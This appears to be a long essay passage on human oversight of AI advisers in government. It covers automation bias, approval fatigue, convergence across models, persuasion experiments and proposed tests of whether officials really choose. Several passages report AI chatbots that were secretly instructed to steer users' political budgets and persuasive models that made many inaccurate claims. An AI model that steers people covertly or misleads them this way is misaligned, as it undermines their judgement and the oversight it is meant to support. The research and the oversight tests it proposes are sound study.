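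The British government has published more about its tools, which it named Humphrey after the civil servant in the television comedy *Yes Minister* who decides what his minister gets to see. One of them, Consult, sorts the public's replies to government consultations by theme. The Scottish government tried it in 2025 on more than 2,000 replies about cosmetic procedures, and officials checked the results against their own sorting. This was a proper test of accuracy on a narrow task, but it didn't cover what happens once officials trust the tool and stop sorting replies themselves.

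Some politicians use AI outside any official programme. Ulf Kristersson, then Sweden's prime minister, said in August 2025 that he often consulted ChatGPT and a rival French chatbot for a second opinion. Critics complained that nobody had voted for ChatGPT. Kristersson said he asked whether he should do the complete opposite. That is a better habit than asking for a plan and approving it, although only he knows how often the answers changed his mind.

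A survey of public-sector workers in several countries, *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026), found that frontline staff use generative AI at least as much as their colleagues but know less about the rules that govern it. It also raises the possibility that employers are filling the time saved with more work. If so, drafting with AI wouldn't give officials any more time for checking.

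They would need that time because the errors aren't spread evenly. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) compared the reasoning of commercial models with the official explanations attached to Romanian bills. It concludes that invented content is a bigger danger than consistent political bias, and that how much a model invents depends on the task and on how well its training data cover the subject. A Romanian deputy who has found a model reliable on European trade law therefore has little reason to trust it on local forestry.

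### Can a human reviewer make things worse?

Many laws deal with these risks by requiring a person to oversee the system. The European Union's AI Act, for example, expects the overseers of high-risk systems to watch for automation bias and to be able to override the output. Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He argues that people mostly can't do the oversight the policies require. In his view, the requirement then does harm, because it makes a faulty system look safe enough to adopt and lets the agency and the seller blame the reviewer when something goes wrong.

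From 2014 to 2019, Poland's job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could overrule the program but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil-liberties group, listed lack of time and fear of supervisors among the reasons. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes Green as saying that human overseers in general are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

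Green would make agencies justify using an algorithm before they adopt it, and show evidence that any human oversight they propose works. The public would then have to review and approve the case. One advantage is that a parliament would have to judge only once whether the program is good enough to use, and could ask for the error rates first, whereas a job centre may have to judge 100,000 recommendations in a year.

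Ellul would doubt that parliament could judge even that. He would expect deputies to call in an expert, who would tell them that the program is efficient. This objection has some force, but the deputies could order a test like the one with the planted command, and they could understand a result of 13.6 per cent without understanding the program.

Another objection is that Green gives up on the reviewer too soon. Sarah Sterz and colleagues (2024) argue that an effective overseer needs the power to intervene, enough information about the system, control over her own conduct, and intentions that fit the role. The Polish clerks had formal power to intervene but little information about the system. Better conditions might have improved their reviews, and the cadets' results suggest that suitable people can learn to resist bad advice. Green can accept this, since he asks only that agencies prove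 that oversight works for the system they want to use.

Another reply is that reviewers are useful for more than catching errors. A claimant who thinks the program has treated her unfairly needs someone who can listen to her and change the decision. This is a good reason to keep a person in the job centre, but it doesn't justify telling the public that the person has checked every case.

Anthropic argues instead that people can oversee an agent without approving every action, as long as they can intervene when it matters. This works better for software, where a programmer can usually undo a bad change, than for a uranium plant, where the government may have spent half the money before anyone sees a reason to intervene.

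### What makes people look harder

Asking people for fewer decisions probably helps them judge each one. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which users who must approve one prompt after another stop paying attention to what they approve. They want developers to build in pauses at the points that matter most, and employers to rotate reviewers and teach them to recognise when they are tired. An experiment in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) also supports interrupting people less. People who received algorithmic advice on every case responded to it weakly and often failed to notice when it was especially useful. Those who received it only at selected moments took more notice of it and made more accurate predictions.

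People also seem to judge advice better if they form a view of their own first. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 participants made a forecast about a municipal task, saw advice, and then made a final forecast. When the advice came from two AI systems, participants gave their original forecast about one-third of the weight in the final one. If a participant first said 60 and both systems said 30, she would typically end up at about 40. If she had seen the advice first, she might not have formed a forecast of her own.

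Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested ways of making people think before they accepted an AI's suggestion, such as having them answer first or wait for the advice. These measures reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did, but participants rated the designs that helped them most the worst. A company that wants satisfied customers therefore has a reason to leave such measures out, and a minister's private office might well switch them off.

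Expertise helps, but it also leads people to delegate more. In the coding sessions, an expert's instruction set off about twelve actions by the agent, and a novice's about five. When a session ran into trouble, experts still reached a verified success 15 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for novices. Experts seem to know what they can safely leave to the agent and how to rescue the work. Mitchell and colleagues fear that experts will lose this knowledge if they stop doing the work themselves, and cite early evidence that extended use of AI weakens the skills needed for oversight. If so, the first generation of officials to use AI planners may supervise them better than the second, which will never have drafted a budget by hand. Developers also train models partly on users' reactions, so they could end up teaching them to produce whatever tired people approve.

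Accountability can make people check advice more carefully or follow it more readily. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (2000) found that students in a simulated flight task made fewer automation-bias errors when they had to answer for their accuracy or their overall performance. Ellul's minister, however, is accountable for failure, which he can defend more easily if he followed the experts. He will read more carefully only if parliament asks him why he accepted their advice and doesn't excuse him just because he followed it.

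Seeing alternatives ought to help as well, since someone with two plans has to work out how they differ. The participants who trusted 87 per cent of flawed plans saw only one plan for each task. A sound plan for the same currency exchange would have shown two separate steps where the flawed one had only one. Comparing plans helps only if they really differ, which using a second AI model can't guarantee.

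### From programmers to ministers

Low-stakes tasks may make people look more careless than they would be in office. A finance minister cares more about her budget than a paid tester cares about a stranger's files, and she has advisers, an opposition and newspapers to help her find mistakes. But she has much less time per page than the tester had per command, and she may wait years to learn whether a plan worked, while a programmer often finds out within seconds.

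Adding more reviewers doesn't always help. In October 2023 the 36 members of the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed a law that stopped the city from charging residents for stolen water meters. After it took effect, councillor Ramiro Rosário revealed that ChatGPT had written it from a 49-word prompt. He had kept this quiet because he thought his colleagues might otherwise reject it. By his account, ChatGPT had added provisions he hadn't thought of, including a 30-day deadline for replacing a meter. Most of the councillors approved that deadline without knowing where it came from.

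The councillors may still have judged the bill. It was short, its purpose was popular, and a councillor who disliked the deadline could have proposed changing it. They were also treating it as a colleague's bill, so the vote is as much evidence about how councils handle uncontroversial proposals as about AI. The council's president first called the case a dangerous precedent and later changed his mind.

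The dangerous command in Anthropic's test was bad whatever the user wanted to build. A politician also has to notice when a competent plan serves the wrong purpose, such as providing cheap power when she cares more about the valley. Programmers reject 39 per cent of plans, which suggests that people can do this when they know what they want and can easily ask for something else. A minister who is given only one plan in a crisis and must decide by Friday has neither advantage.

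## Does AI advice narrow the options or change the goals?

A minister who has a month to decide, rather than a few days, can ask for a second plan and check both against what she set out to achieve. This protects her only if the second plan really differs from the first and the advice hasn't changed her aims in the meantime. Ellul expected neither condition to hold, because he thought that proper analysis leads experts to roughly the same solution and that people come to want whatever the available means can deliver.

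### Do competent analysts agree?

*Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2022) compared the work of 73 research teams that used the same survey data from many countries. Each team tested whether more immigration reduces public support for government social policies. Some found a large negative effect and others a large positive one. Breznau and colleagues then coded every decision they could identify in each team's work, but these decisions left more than 95 per cent of the variation in the teams' numerical results unexplained.

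Calling in another technician, as Ellul's ministers do, would only have added a 74th estimate. Survey data may be too weak to settle how immigration affects attitudes. But many government decisions depend on how people will behave, and analysis of such questions often leaves several defensible answers.

AI analysts also reach different results from the same data. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) reports nearly 5,000 analyses that AI agents ran on three datasets. Each agent received the data, a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, and chose its own methods. A separate AI auditor threw out a third of the analyses for serious faults, but the rest still contradicted one another. When the agents tested whether people who watch more television news hold policy views that fit their declared ideology better, they disagreed even about the direction of the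 effect.

Bertran and colleagues told some agents that the hypothesis was implausible and openly encouraged others to look for support. Depending on the dataset, the encouraged agents supported the hypothesis 34 to 66 percentage points more often. An office that wants a particular answer could therefore commission a hundred analyses and send the minister the one it likes. She would see a competent technical report and wouldn't know about the other ninety-nine. An honest office could use the same method to show her the full range of results, which no ministry could have afforded when each analysis needed a human team.

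### The same idea from different models

Models resemble each other much more when people ask them for ideas. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) put 100 open-ended questions to more than 70 models, 50 times each. The study converted each answer into numbers representing its meaning, then scored how similar pairs of answers were, with 1 as the maximum. One model's answers to the same question averaged above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Answers from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most compared it to a river.

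Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two answers to the same question share a topic and a format, which raises their similarity score even if the ideas differ. "Time is a river" and "time is a thief" can easily score 0.7. They found that 20 to 32 per cent of pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study by Jiang and colleagues scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the convergence is real. But that study didn't put the same questions to people, so it can't show whether models converge more than people, who have also compared time to a river since antiquity.

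Other researchers have compared models' ideas with people's. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), people's product ideas had an average similarity of 0.609, while the models' ideas scored between 0.738 and 0.817, depending on the prompt. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) also finds that people's ideas vary more than those of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, though one common similarity measure made the gap look two to three times as large as measures that sort ideas into categories did.

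Models give the same short answers but contradict one another in long analyses. Suppose that a model makes the conventional choice 80 per cent of the time, and that its choices are independent. Answers with a single choice will mostly match, but an analysis with ten choices will be conventional throughout only about 11 per cent of the time (0.8¹⁰). So a minister who asks three models for the best energy policy may get the same idea from all three, even though they would disagree about its cost.

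### Policy options and budgets

In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) asked models from eight families to name, in a sentence, the best or most promising policy response to climate change. For each family, they compared the base model, which has only learned to predict text, with post-trained versions, which developers have taught to follow instructions and give answers people like.

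Post-training greatly narrowed the proposals. In the large post-trained models, the odds that an answer mentioned renewable energy were about 45 times those in the base models. If a base model mentioned it in 10 per cent of its answers, the post-trained model would mention it in 83 per cent. Social and political approaches became rare, as did proposals for a different economic system. In answers about poverty and homelessness, post-training favoured retraining and a universal basic income, and pushed out reforms of pensions and of how landlords operate.

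This is good evidence that something other than technical necessity causes the narrowing, because the physics of the climate and the price of solar panels don't change when a company tunes its model. Post-training made the smaller open models less likely to mention nuclear power, while newer commercial models mention it much more often. If only one energy policy were feasible, at least one of these groups would have missed it. That counts against defending Ellul on the grounds that tuning helps the model find the best option, though renewable energy is a sensible reply to somebody who wants one solution in one sentence.

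*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), a study of AI and legal judgement, lists likely reasons why models from rival companies agree: developers train them on overlapping web text, with similar objectives and tuning. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that an answer is right. A minister can't tell from the answers alone whether five models agree because they learned from the same web pages or because only one policy is feasible. If she knew that shared training was the cause, she could look for a model trained differently or ask people who disagree with the models. Neither would help if a real technical limit had ruled out the other policies.

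Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, asked four models to divide the social budgets of Spain and Germany among twelve areas. On average the models gave pensions 15.3 per cent of the Spanish budget, compared with a European norm of 40 to 45 per cent, and housing 8.7 per cent, compared with about 2 per cent. Part of the gap arises because the twelve areas include education and the environment, which the European figures leave out. But all four models leaned the same way in both countries.

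The models' similar budgets were neither necessary nor, in the short run, feasible. A Spanish government that adopted one would have to break its commitments to millions of pensioners, and Ellul thought no government could escape inherited constraints of this kind. His technicians could hardly have proposed such a budget. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán suggest that the models reflect what people talk about, such as the housing crisis, more than what governments have to pay for.

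The models also disagreed about amounts. GPT-4o gave Spanish pensions 7.9 per cent of a $390 billion budget and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 gave them 25.6 per cent, a difference of about $69 billion. An official who consulted both would have seen that she had a choice to make. Some of the advice, however, was barely tailored to Spain. GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 proposed nearly the same division for both countries, although the prompts described quite different problems. All four models were fairly old by the time of the experiment in April 2026, and their successors may adapt better.

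### Getting more variety

Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, found that leading models often return to a few standard answers when many others would be valid. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) reports that models can readily produce long lists of valid answers when someone asks for a hundred, so a lack of answers doesn't explain the convergence. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) is a little more encouraging. Across 155 topics, it found that the variety of claims in models' answers had generally increased over time, though it was still below that of a basic web search. A minister's aide with a search engine could therefore still find claims that a model leaves out.

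Better prompts help somewhat. Schaeffer and colleagues asked models to write as a poet known for startling images, or to avoid the metaphor most models would choose. Among answers they could classify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48 per cent to about 35. The number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly, so the models mostly spread their answers more evenly over ideas they were already using. Peter and colleagues had models brainstorm before proposing a climate policy, which brought back neglected options only to a limited extent. ClimateGPT, a model trained for climate questions, kept more of the original variety.

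How people use the assistant also matters. In a writing experiment, *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026), people who worked with two AI assistants in different roles produced about as wide a variety of ideas as people who wrote without AI. A single assistant made different people's ideas more alike, and the essays were no better than those written with two. *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) found that an AI system narrowed people's ideas when it made suggestions or led the work, but not when it asked questions. An AI adviser that starts by asking a minister what worries her about flooding a valley may therefore leave her more options than one that starts with a plan.

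Some evidence suggests that AI can propose policies human experts miss. *Can Large Language Models Become Policy Refinement Partners?* (2025) compared recommendations on Chinese social security and judged DeepSeek-R1's more innovative than those of human researchers. The comparison covered only ten papers and relied on qualitative judgement, and the study warns that such proposals can ignore how institutions work. When ChatGPT drafted the Porto Alegre councillor's bill, it also included a provision he hadn't thought of.

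AI advice can give each person more options while making everyone's options more alike. A mayor who has thought of two ways to reduce traffic may get five from a model, which leaves her better off. But if a hundred mayors get the same five, a local idea that would have worked elsewhere may never be tried. Ellul's ministers had few options because their experts had ruled out the rest. Each of these mayors has more options than before, so the loss is visible only when someone compares the towns.

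### How far a conversation moves people

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) asked 299 Americans to act as a mayor and divide leftover funds among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. Each participant proposed a budget, discussed it with a chatbot and then submitted a final version. The researchers had secretly instructed some of the chatbots to favour liberal or conservative positions.

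| Average change in share of budget (percentage points) | Democrats with a conservative chatbot | Republicans with a liberal chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

In both groups, participants moved a little over 8 per cent of the money towards the other party's priorities. The conversations were short, averaging about five exchanges, and the chatbots ran on GPT-3.5, a weak model by current standards. But the city was hypothetical, and Fisher and colleagues measured only the immediate effect.

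*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured how long such changes last. Nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with models instructed to persuade them. A conversation of about nine minutes with one of the leading models moved opinion by roughly 9 to 12 points on a 100-point scale. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained, so an initial shift of ten points would have shrunk to about four.

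Ordinary use may have much smaller effects. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), researchers gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. After eight weeks, opinion had shifted by 0.034 standard deviations, or the equivalent of about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. A single openly persuasive conversation shifted it by the equivalent of 21 points. The small effect may not apply to a minister who uses an AI planner, because she would discuss economic policy with it every day, while most people rarely discuss the subject with a chatbot.

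Many models also follow the user's politics more than they resist them. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) finds that models pull their advice towards their own positions most on moral questions and least on policy. On policy, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra mostly amplified the user's existing leaning. Claude Sonnet 5 reached no conclusion in 89 per cent of its answers, while xAI's Grok 4.6 based its advice on its own position about five times as much as Claude did. An AI planner that amplifies a minister's existing view won't replace her goals, but she may never hear the best reason to change them.

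### Reasons, steering and costs

People can change a goal in different ways, and Ellul's claim concerns only some of them. Suppose a minister wants to close her country's coal plants by 2030 instead of 2035, and would accept up to 20 billion euros in extra costs to do so. Her AI planner reports, correctly, that the earlier date would cost 30 billion more, so she chooses 2035. If it had cost 12 billion more, she would have kept to 2030. She has changed her target after learning its cost, but she values closing the plants early as much as she did before.

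The planner might instead persuade her with reasons. It argues that miners in their fifties can't easily retrain, and she decides that an early closure is worth only 8 billion. Her priorities have changed, but she can state the reason, check it and hear what the unions and doctors say about it. If the planner steers her, her priorities change without such a reason. For example, it might describe every plan in terms of security of supply and never mention air pollution, until she stops thinking about pollution.

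The budget experiment looks mostly like steering. Fisher and colleagues found no significant difference in persuasion techniques between the biased and neutral chatbots, but the chatbots framed the choice differently, with conservative ones talking about the safety of citizens and liberal ones about a more equal society. Nearly half the participants asked the chatbot for its opinion on the budget, and only a fifth asked for facts. About 54 per cent of those with a biased chatbot recognised the bias, but they were influenced about as much as those who didn't.

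Warnings may help more than that suggests, because people who spot a bias differ in other ways from people who don't. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe (2026) told a randomly chosen group that the model was biased against their party. The warning reduced the model's persuasive effect by 28 per cent, so most of the effect remained.

At first, the British experiments look more like persuasion by reasons. Models persuaded people best when told to provide facts and evidence, and tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. But methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. One version of GPT-4o produced more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use information. Participants could not check that many claims in nine minutes, so a participant who thought she had learned the costs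 of a policy may have believed some false claims about them.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence that the volume of text matters. AI systems moved opinion 4.6 points further than elite debaters, who had chosen the issues and researched them in advance. The AI replies averaged 294 words and the debaters' replies 54. When the researchers limited an AI system to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. A minister could therefore ask her planner for its three best reasons and have someone check them.

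Models can also influence the moral outlook behind a policy. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), people talked to models that favoured either moral rules or the best overall consequences. Both kinds changed people's moral inclinations, but only the shift towards rules affected their views on policy, for example by making them less favourable to legalising assisted dying. Ellul would probably have expected the opposite, since he thought concern for results was driving out every other standard. In this experiment, the people who wrote the models' instructions decided which standard became more influential.

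### Changing a goal after learning its cost

The American philosopher John Dewey would have denied that a minister loses anything when she changes her target after learning what she would have to give up to reach it. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), he used Charles Lamb's comic story about the discovery of roast pork. A house burns down with the pigs inside, the owners find that they like the taste, and from then on people burn down houses whenever they want roast pork. For Dewey, the story is absurd because these people value the end without considering what the means destroy. A sensible person would take the loss of the house into account and choose another meal or look for a less destructive way to cook.

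This is a strong objection to treating every changed goal as a defeat, and it fits both Habermas's pragmatist model and Ellul's own view that ends and means are inseparable. A minister who kept the 2030 target regardless of the consequences would be deciding badly and would be no freer.

Dewey and Ellul differ on what makes the goal change. In Dewey's kind of deliberation, the minister revises her goal based on what she would really have to give up and everything she cares about, so different sacrifices would have led her to a different goal. In Ellul's account, the goal shifts towards whatever the method handles well. If every report gives the price of electricity and none mentions the valley that a dam would flood, she may come to describe her aim as cheap power, though nobody has shown her that the valley is too expensive to save.

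A person who deliberates well doesn't always give up her goal. A minister may learn that closing the coal plants by 2030 would cost 30 billion, refuse to move the date, and either tell the planner to find a cheaper way or raise a tax. If a minister always changes her goals and never the proposed means, Ellul's description fits her much better than Dewey's.

We can't tell from the persuasion experiments which description is more common. Fisher's participants had no true costs to discover, and the British studies didn't vary the cost of a policy to see whether people's goals changed with it. The experiments show that AI advice can change political judgements, sometimes for a month or more, but they don't show that means come to define ends, as Ellul claims.

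Limited evidence suggests that people don't readily adopt a machine's goals as their own. *Optimized but Unowned* (2026) compared personal goals that people wrote themselves with goals that an AI model wrote for them. The AI's goals were more specific and better formed, but people felt less committed to them and had done much less about them two weeks later. Government programmes differ from personal goals, since a ministry can carry out an aim that its minister doesn't much care about. But the minister might object less when the next plan omits that aim.

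## How to tell a real choice from a ratification

To tell whether a minister chose a plan or only ratified it, we have to know what she would have done if her goals had been different, so a record of what she signed isn't enough.

The acceptance rate is the easiest figure to collect, but it is a poor measure of whether reviewers are exercising judgment. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 plans violate the stated goal. A reviewer who approves 950 plans at random, including about 47 of the bad ones, has the same 95 per cent acceptance rate as a reviewer who approves exactly the 950 sound ones.

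If somebody knows how many plans are faulty, the approval rate can show the minimum number of faulty plans a reviewer let through. For example, if 50 of 1,000 plans are faulty and she approves 990, she has approved at least 40 faulty ones. But usually nobody knows how many are faulty. A low approval rate isn't evidence of control either, because people can refuse at random. And a minister may have influence even when she approves nearly everything, because, as Aghion and Tirole warned, officials may hold back proposals they know she would refuse. An investigator therefore has to change something, such as the plan or the goal, and see whether the decision changes.

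### Planting errors

In a planted-error test, an investigator mixes plans that violate the stated goal with ordinary ones, without telling the reviewer which are which. If she approves a faulty plan, the investigator withdraws it before it takes effect. Her score is her approval rate for sound plans minus her approval rate for faulty ones. A reviewer who approves 95 per cent of both kinds at random scores zero, while one who approves every sound plan and rejects every faulty one scores 100 points.

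The type of planted error matters. Suppose a minister has told her planner to meet the demand for electricity without flooding a certain valley. One planted plan contains an engineering mistake, and another is a competent plan for a dam that floods the valley. Her staff might well catch the mistake, but that would show only that they are good engineers. If she really decides, she should also refuse the dam far more often than she refuses sound plans. If she only ratifies, she should approve it about as often as any other competent plan. The commands that Anthropic planted for its testers are more like the engineering mistake.

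Airports already test security screeners in much this way. Software adds the image of a gun or a knife to the X-ray of an ordinary bag, and the screener learns afterwards that it was a test. People who know about such tests probably look harder, so a single trial may overstate how well they usually perform. Continual testing reduces this problem because they then take the same extra care in their everyday work.

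A perfect score doesn't show that a minister had a real choice. She may catch every plan that violates her goal and still see only one acceptable plan each time, written by someone who wants to spend far more than she does.

### Changing the goal

A goal-change test begins before the planner drafts a plan. An investigator gives the planner one goal in half the runs and a different one in the other half. The investigator then shows each draft to an official who has been told the same goal, and records which plan the official adopts. People who don't know which goal was set should classify the plans by what the plans would do, since a planner can describe the same dam as cheap power or as care for the countryside.

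The natural measure is mutual information, which is how much knowing the goal reduces uncertainty about the adopted plan. Uncertainty here means entropy, *H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability of each outcome. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0 bits. Mutual information is the entropy of the plan minus its average entropy once the goal is known.

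Suppose the goal is either cheap power or saving the valley, each equally often, and the possible plans are a dam and wind farms. Officials adopt the dam 90 per cent of the time when the goal is cheap power and 30 per cent of the time when it is saving the valley. Overall they adopt it 60 per cent of the time, which gives an entropy of 0.971 bits. Once the goal is known, the entropy is 0.469 bits for cheap power and 0.881 for saving the valley, or 0.675 on average. The mutual information between goal and plan is 0.971 − 0.675, or about 0.30 bits.

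| Dam adopted when the goal is cheap power | Dam adopted when the goal is saving the valley | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0 bits |
| 90% | 30% | 0.30 bits |
| 90% | 10% | 0.53 bits |
| 100% | 0% | 1 bit |
| 0% | 100% | 1 bit |

At 0 bits the goal made no difference to the outcome, and at 1 bit it determined the outcome. A planner that always does the opposite of what it is told also scores 1 bit, as the last row shows, so somebody also has to check that the plans suit the goals.

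People who believe in control expect a figure near 1 bit when the two goals call for different sacrifices, and people who believe in ratification expect one near 0. Measuring the drafts as well as the adopted plans would help explain the result. If the drafts score 0.30 bits and the adopted plans 0.53, the officials are sending back plans that don't fit the goal. If both score 0.30, their review added nothing measurable.

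The test needs enough runs to make a perfect score by chance unlikely. With two runs for each goal, a planner that ignores the goal and tosses a coin between two plans will score a perfect 1 bit one time in eight. With ten runs for each goal, it will do so about once in half a million tries.

A score of 0 bits still wouldn't prove Ellul right. The dam may be better for both goals, which would be technical necessity. But in Romer and Rosenthal's model, a single proposer and a terrible fallback can produce the same score even though cheaper plans exist.

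### Looking for what was left out

To tell those two cases apart, someone has to look for feasible plans that the planner left out. In an option audit, independent teams receive the planner's goal, budget and legal limits, but not its proposals, and list every feasible plan they can find. A separate panel, which doesn't know who proposed what, removes any that wouldn't work. The audit measures how many feasible plans never reached the minister and how many of those would have served her goal better.

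If Ellul is right, almost no plans should survive the panel except variants of the official one. If power lies with whoever writes the list, several plans should survive, and those left off the list should tend to be ones its writer dislikes. If the minister is in control, her list may also be short, but the plans left off it should be ones she would have rejected.

No audit finds every feasible plan, but the overlap between two teams' lists gives a rough idea of how many are still missing. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way. If one team finds 12 plans and another finds 10, with 6 in common, the second team has found half of the first team's plans. It has probably found about half of all the feasible plans, so there should be around 20. The teams have found 16 between them, which leaves about four that neither has found.

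The estimate is reliable only if the teams search independently. Two AI models with similar training may produce the same ten plans, and the estimate would then be ten even if many others exist. At least one team should therefore consist of people whose goals differ from the planner's, such as the residents of the valley.

The panel is the weak point because its members are also technicians and may share the planner's idea of what is feasible. What other places have done is often better evidence. After East Chicago passed a smoke law, Gary could hardly claim that such a law was impossible.

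### Writing the goals down first

The first three tests take the minister's goals as given, so they would not detect a planner that changes those goals. To make a before-and-after record, the minister writes down her goals and what she would give up for each, before she sees any plan, and someone else keeps the paper. After she approves a plan, she states her goals again, and an investigator compares the two versions.

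A minister who wants to close her coal plants early can write down beforehand the most she would spend to do it. If she then learns that early closure would cost more than her limit and accepts a later date, the limit explains the change. If it would cost less and she moves the date anyway, something other than cost changed her mind, and she should be able to say what. Ratification can be measured by the share of changes that neither her stated limits nor a reason she can defend explains.

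Ellul would predict that most changes to the goals bring them closer to what the plan already delivers. Someone who believes the minister is in control would predict that the goals mostly hold until the cost passes the stated limit, and that the minister sometimes keeps the goal and sends back the plan. Goals also change because of elections, floods and newspaper stories, so a fair test needs a comparison group of officials who write down their goals but see no AI plan in the meantime.

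Some ministers couldn't fill in the paper because they wouldn't know what they wanted until they had compared some plans. Nobody could then use the record to show that these ministers were in charge, though their uncertainty isn't a sign of weakness. British ministers in early 2020 might have left most of the paper blank.

The exercise would probably also change the behaviour it is meant to measure, because people who first form their own view seem better able to weigh advice. A ministry that wants to keep control therefore has a reason to do the exercise every time.

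### How much of the decision is the human's?

Engineers have tried to reduce the human contribution to a single number. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, define a person's causal responsibility as the share of the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once everything the machine did is known. If *Z* is the outcome,

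responsibility = *H*(*Z* | everything the machine did) / *H*(*Z*).

When the machine only recommends and the person decides, this becomes *H*(*X* | *Y*) / *H*(*X*), where *Y* is the recommendation and *X* is the person's choice. If a machine recommends approval for half of all applications and refusal for the other half, an official who always follows it has a share of zero, because anyone who knows the recommendation knows the result. If she departs from it 5 per cent of the time, equally often for approvals and refusals, her share is 29 per cent. If she departs from it 1 per cent of the time, her share is 8 per cent.

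Douer and Meyer applied the model to a weapon system that sorts objects into targets and things that only resemble targets. A human operator sees different evidence from the machine's, considers its classification and makes the final choice. They assumed the operator is perfectly rational and knows how good the machine is. The operator's share falls below 20 per cent when the machine is more than twice as good as the operator at telling the two apart, and is close to zero when the machine is more than three times as good.

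The share falls because the operator is reasoning well. The better the machine's evidence is compared with her own, the less often her own should change her mind, so a sensible operator very rarely overrules a much better machine, even if she has the legal power to do so. In the model, the result is the same whether she must approve each shot or can only call one off, because she gets the same information either way. Douer and Meyer therefore call simple demands to keep a human in the loop potentially "misleading and futile". They add that the human may still take the legal blame for results she hardly affected.

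One result is more encouraging for politicians. When the machine was three times as good as the operator but she weighed the possible mistakes very differently from its designers, her share rose from under 10 per cent to between 40 and 50 per cent. Her different priorities gave her a reason to depart from the machine's recommendation even though it was better at the task. A minister who cares more about the valley than her planner does is in a similar position, provided she notices the difference.

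The number has two weaknesses as a test of ratification. It rises with any departure from the machine's recommendations, even a random one. It is also uninformative when the recommendation never varies. If a planner recommends all 1,000 plans in the opening example, the simplified formula gives both reviewers a share of 100 per cent, even though one of them isn't reading them.

The ResQu share also leaves out whoever sets the goal. If a minister tells the planner what she wants, receives a plan that fits and approves it every time, the recommendation fully determines the outcome, so her ResQu share is zero. Yet if a different goal would have produced a different plan, the goal-change test gives her a full bit, because she determined the plan by setting the goal even though her review added nothing. Most advocates of AI planning have this arrangement in mind, so a low ResQu share would not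 refute them.

Douer and Meyer call their model an initial step, and the follow-up, *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019), describes the work as a proof of concept. Using the measure outside a laboratory requires estimating probabilities from many similar decisions made under stable conditions, and a credit office has plenty of such decisions.

### When the score is the decision

European judges have had to deal with ratification in credit offices. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. There are exceptions, such as explicit consent. A company might hope to escape the rule by having an employee approve whatever the computer proposes.

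The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a version of this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (C-634/21, 2023), usually known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told the woman her score and, in broad terms, how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

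The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that had referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. The judges also worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the woman couldn't get an explanation, because the agency wouldn't owe her one and the bank didn't know how the score worked. In the economists' terms, the Court attached the legal duties to real authority, so they applied to the agency even though the bank had formal authority.

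But the evidence for that authority was thin. The Court relied on the referring court's description of what lenders do, as a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out. "Almost all cases" is an acceptance rate, which doesn't show whether the score caused the refusals. A bank that examined every file might have refused nearly all the same people without the score. A regulator could test whether the score determines the decision by giving loan officers identical files with different scores attached and seeing whether their answers follow the score.

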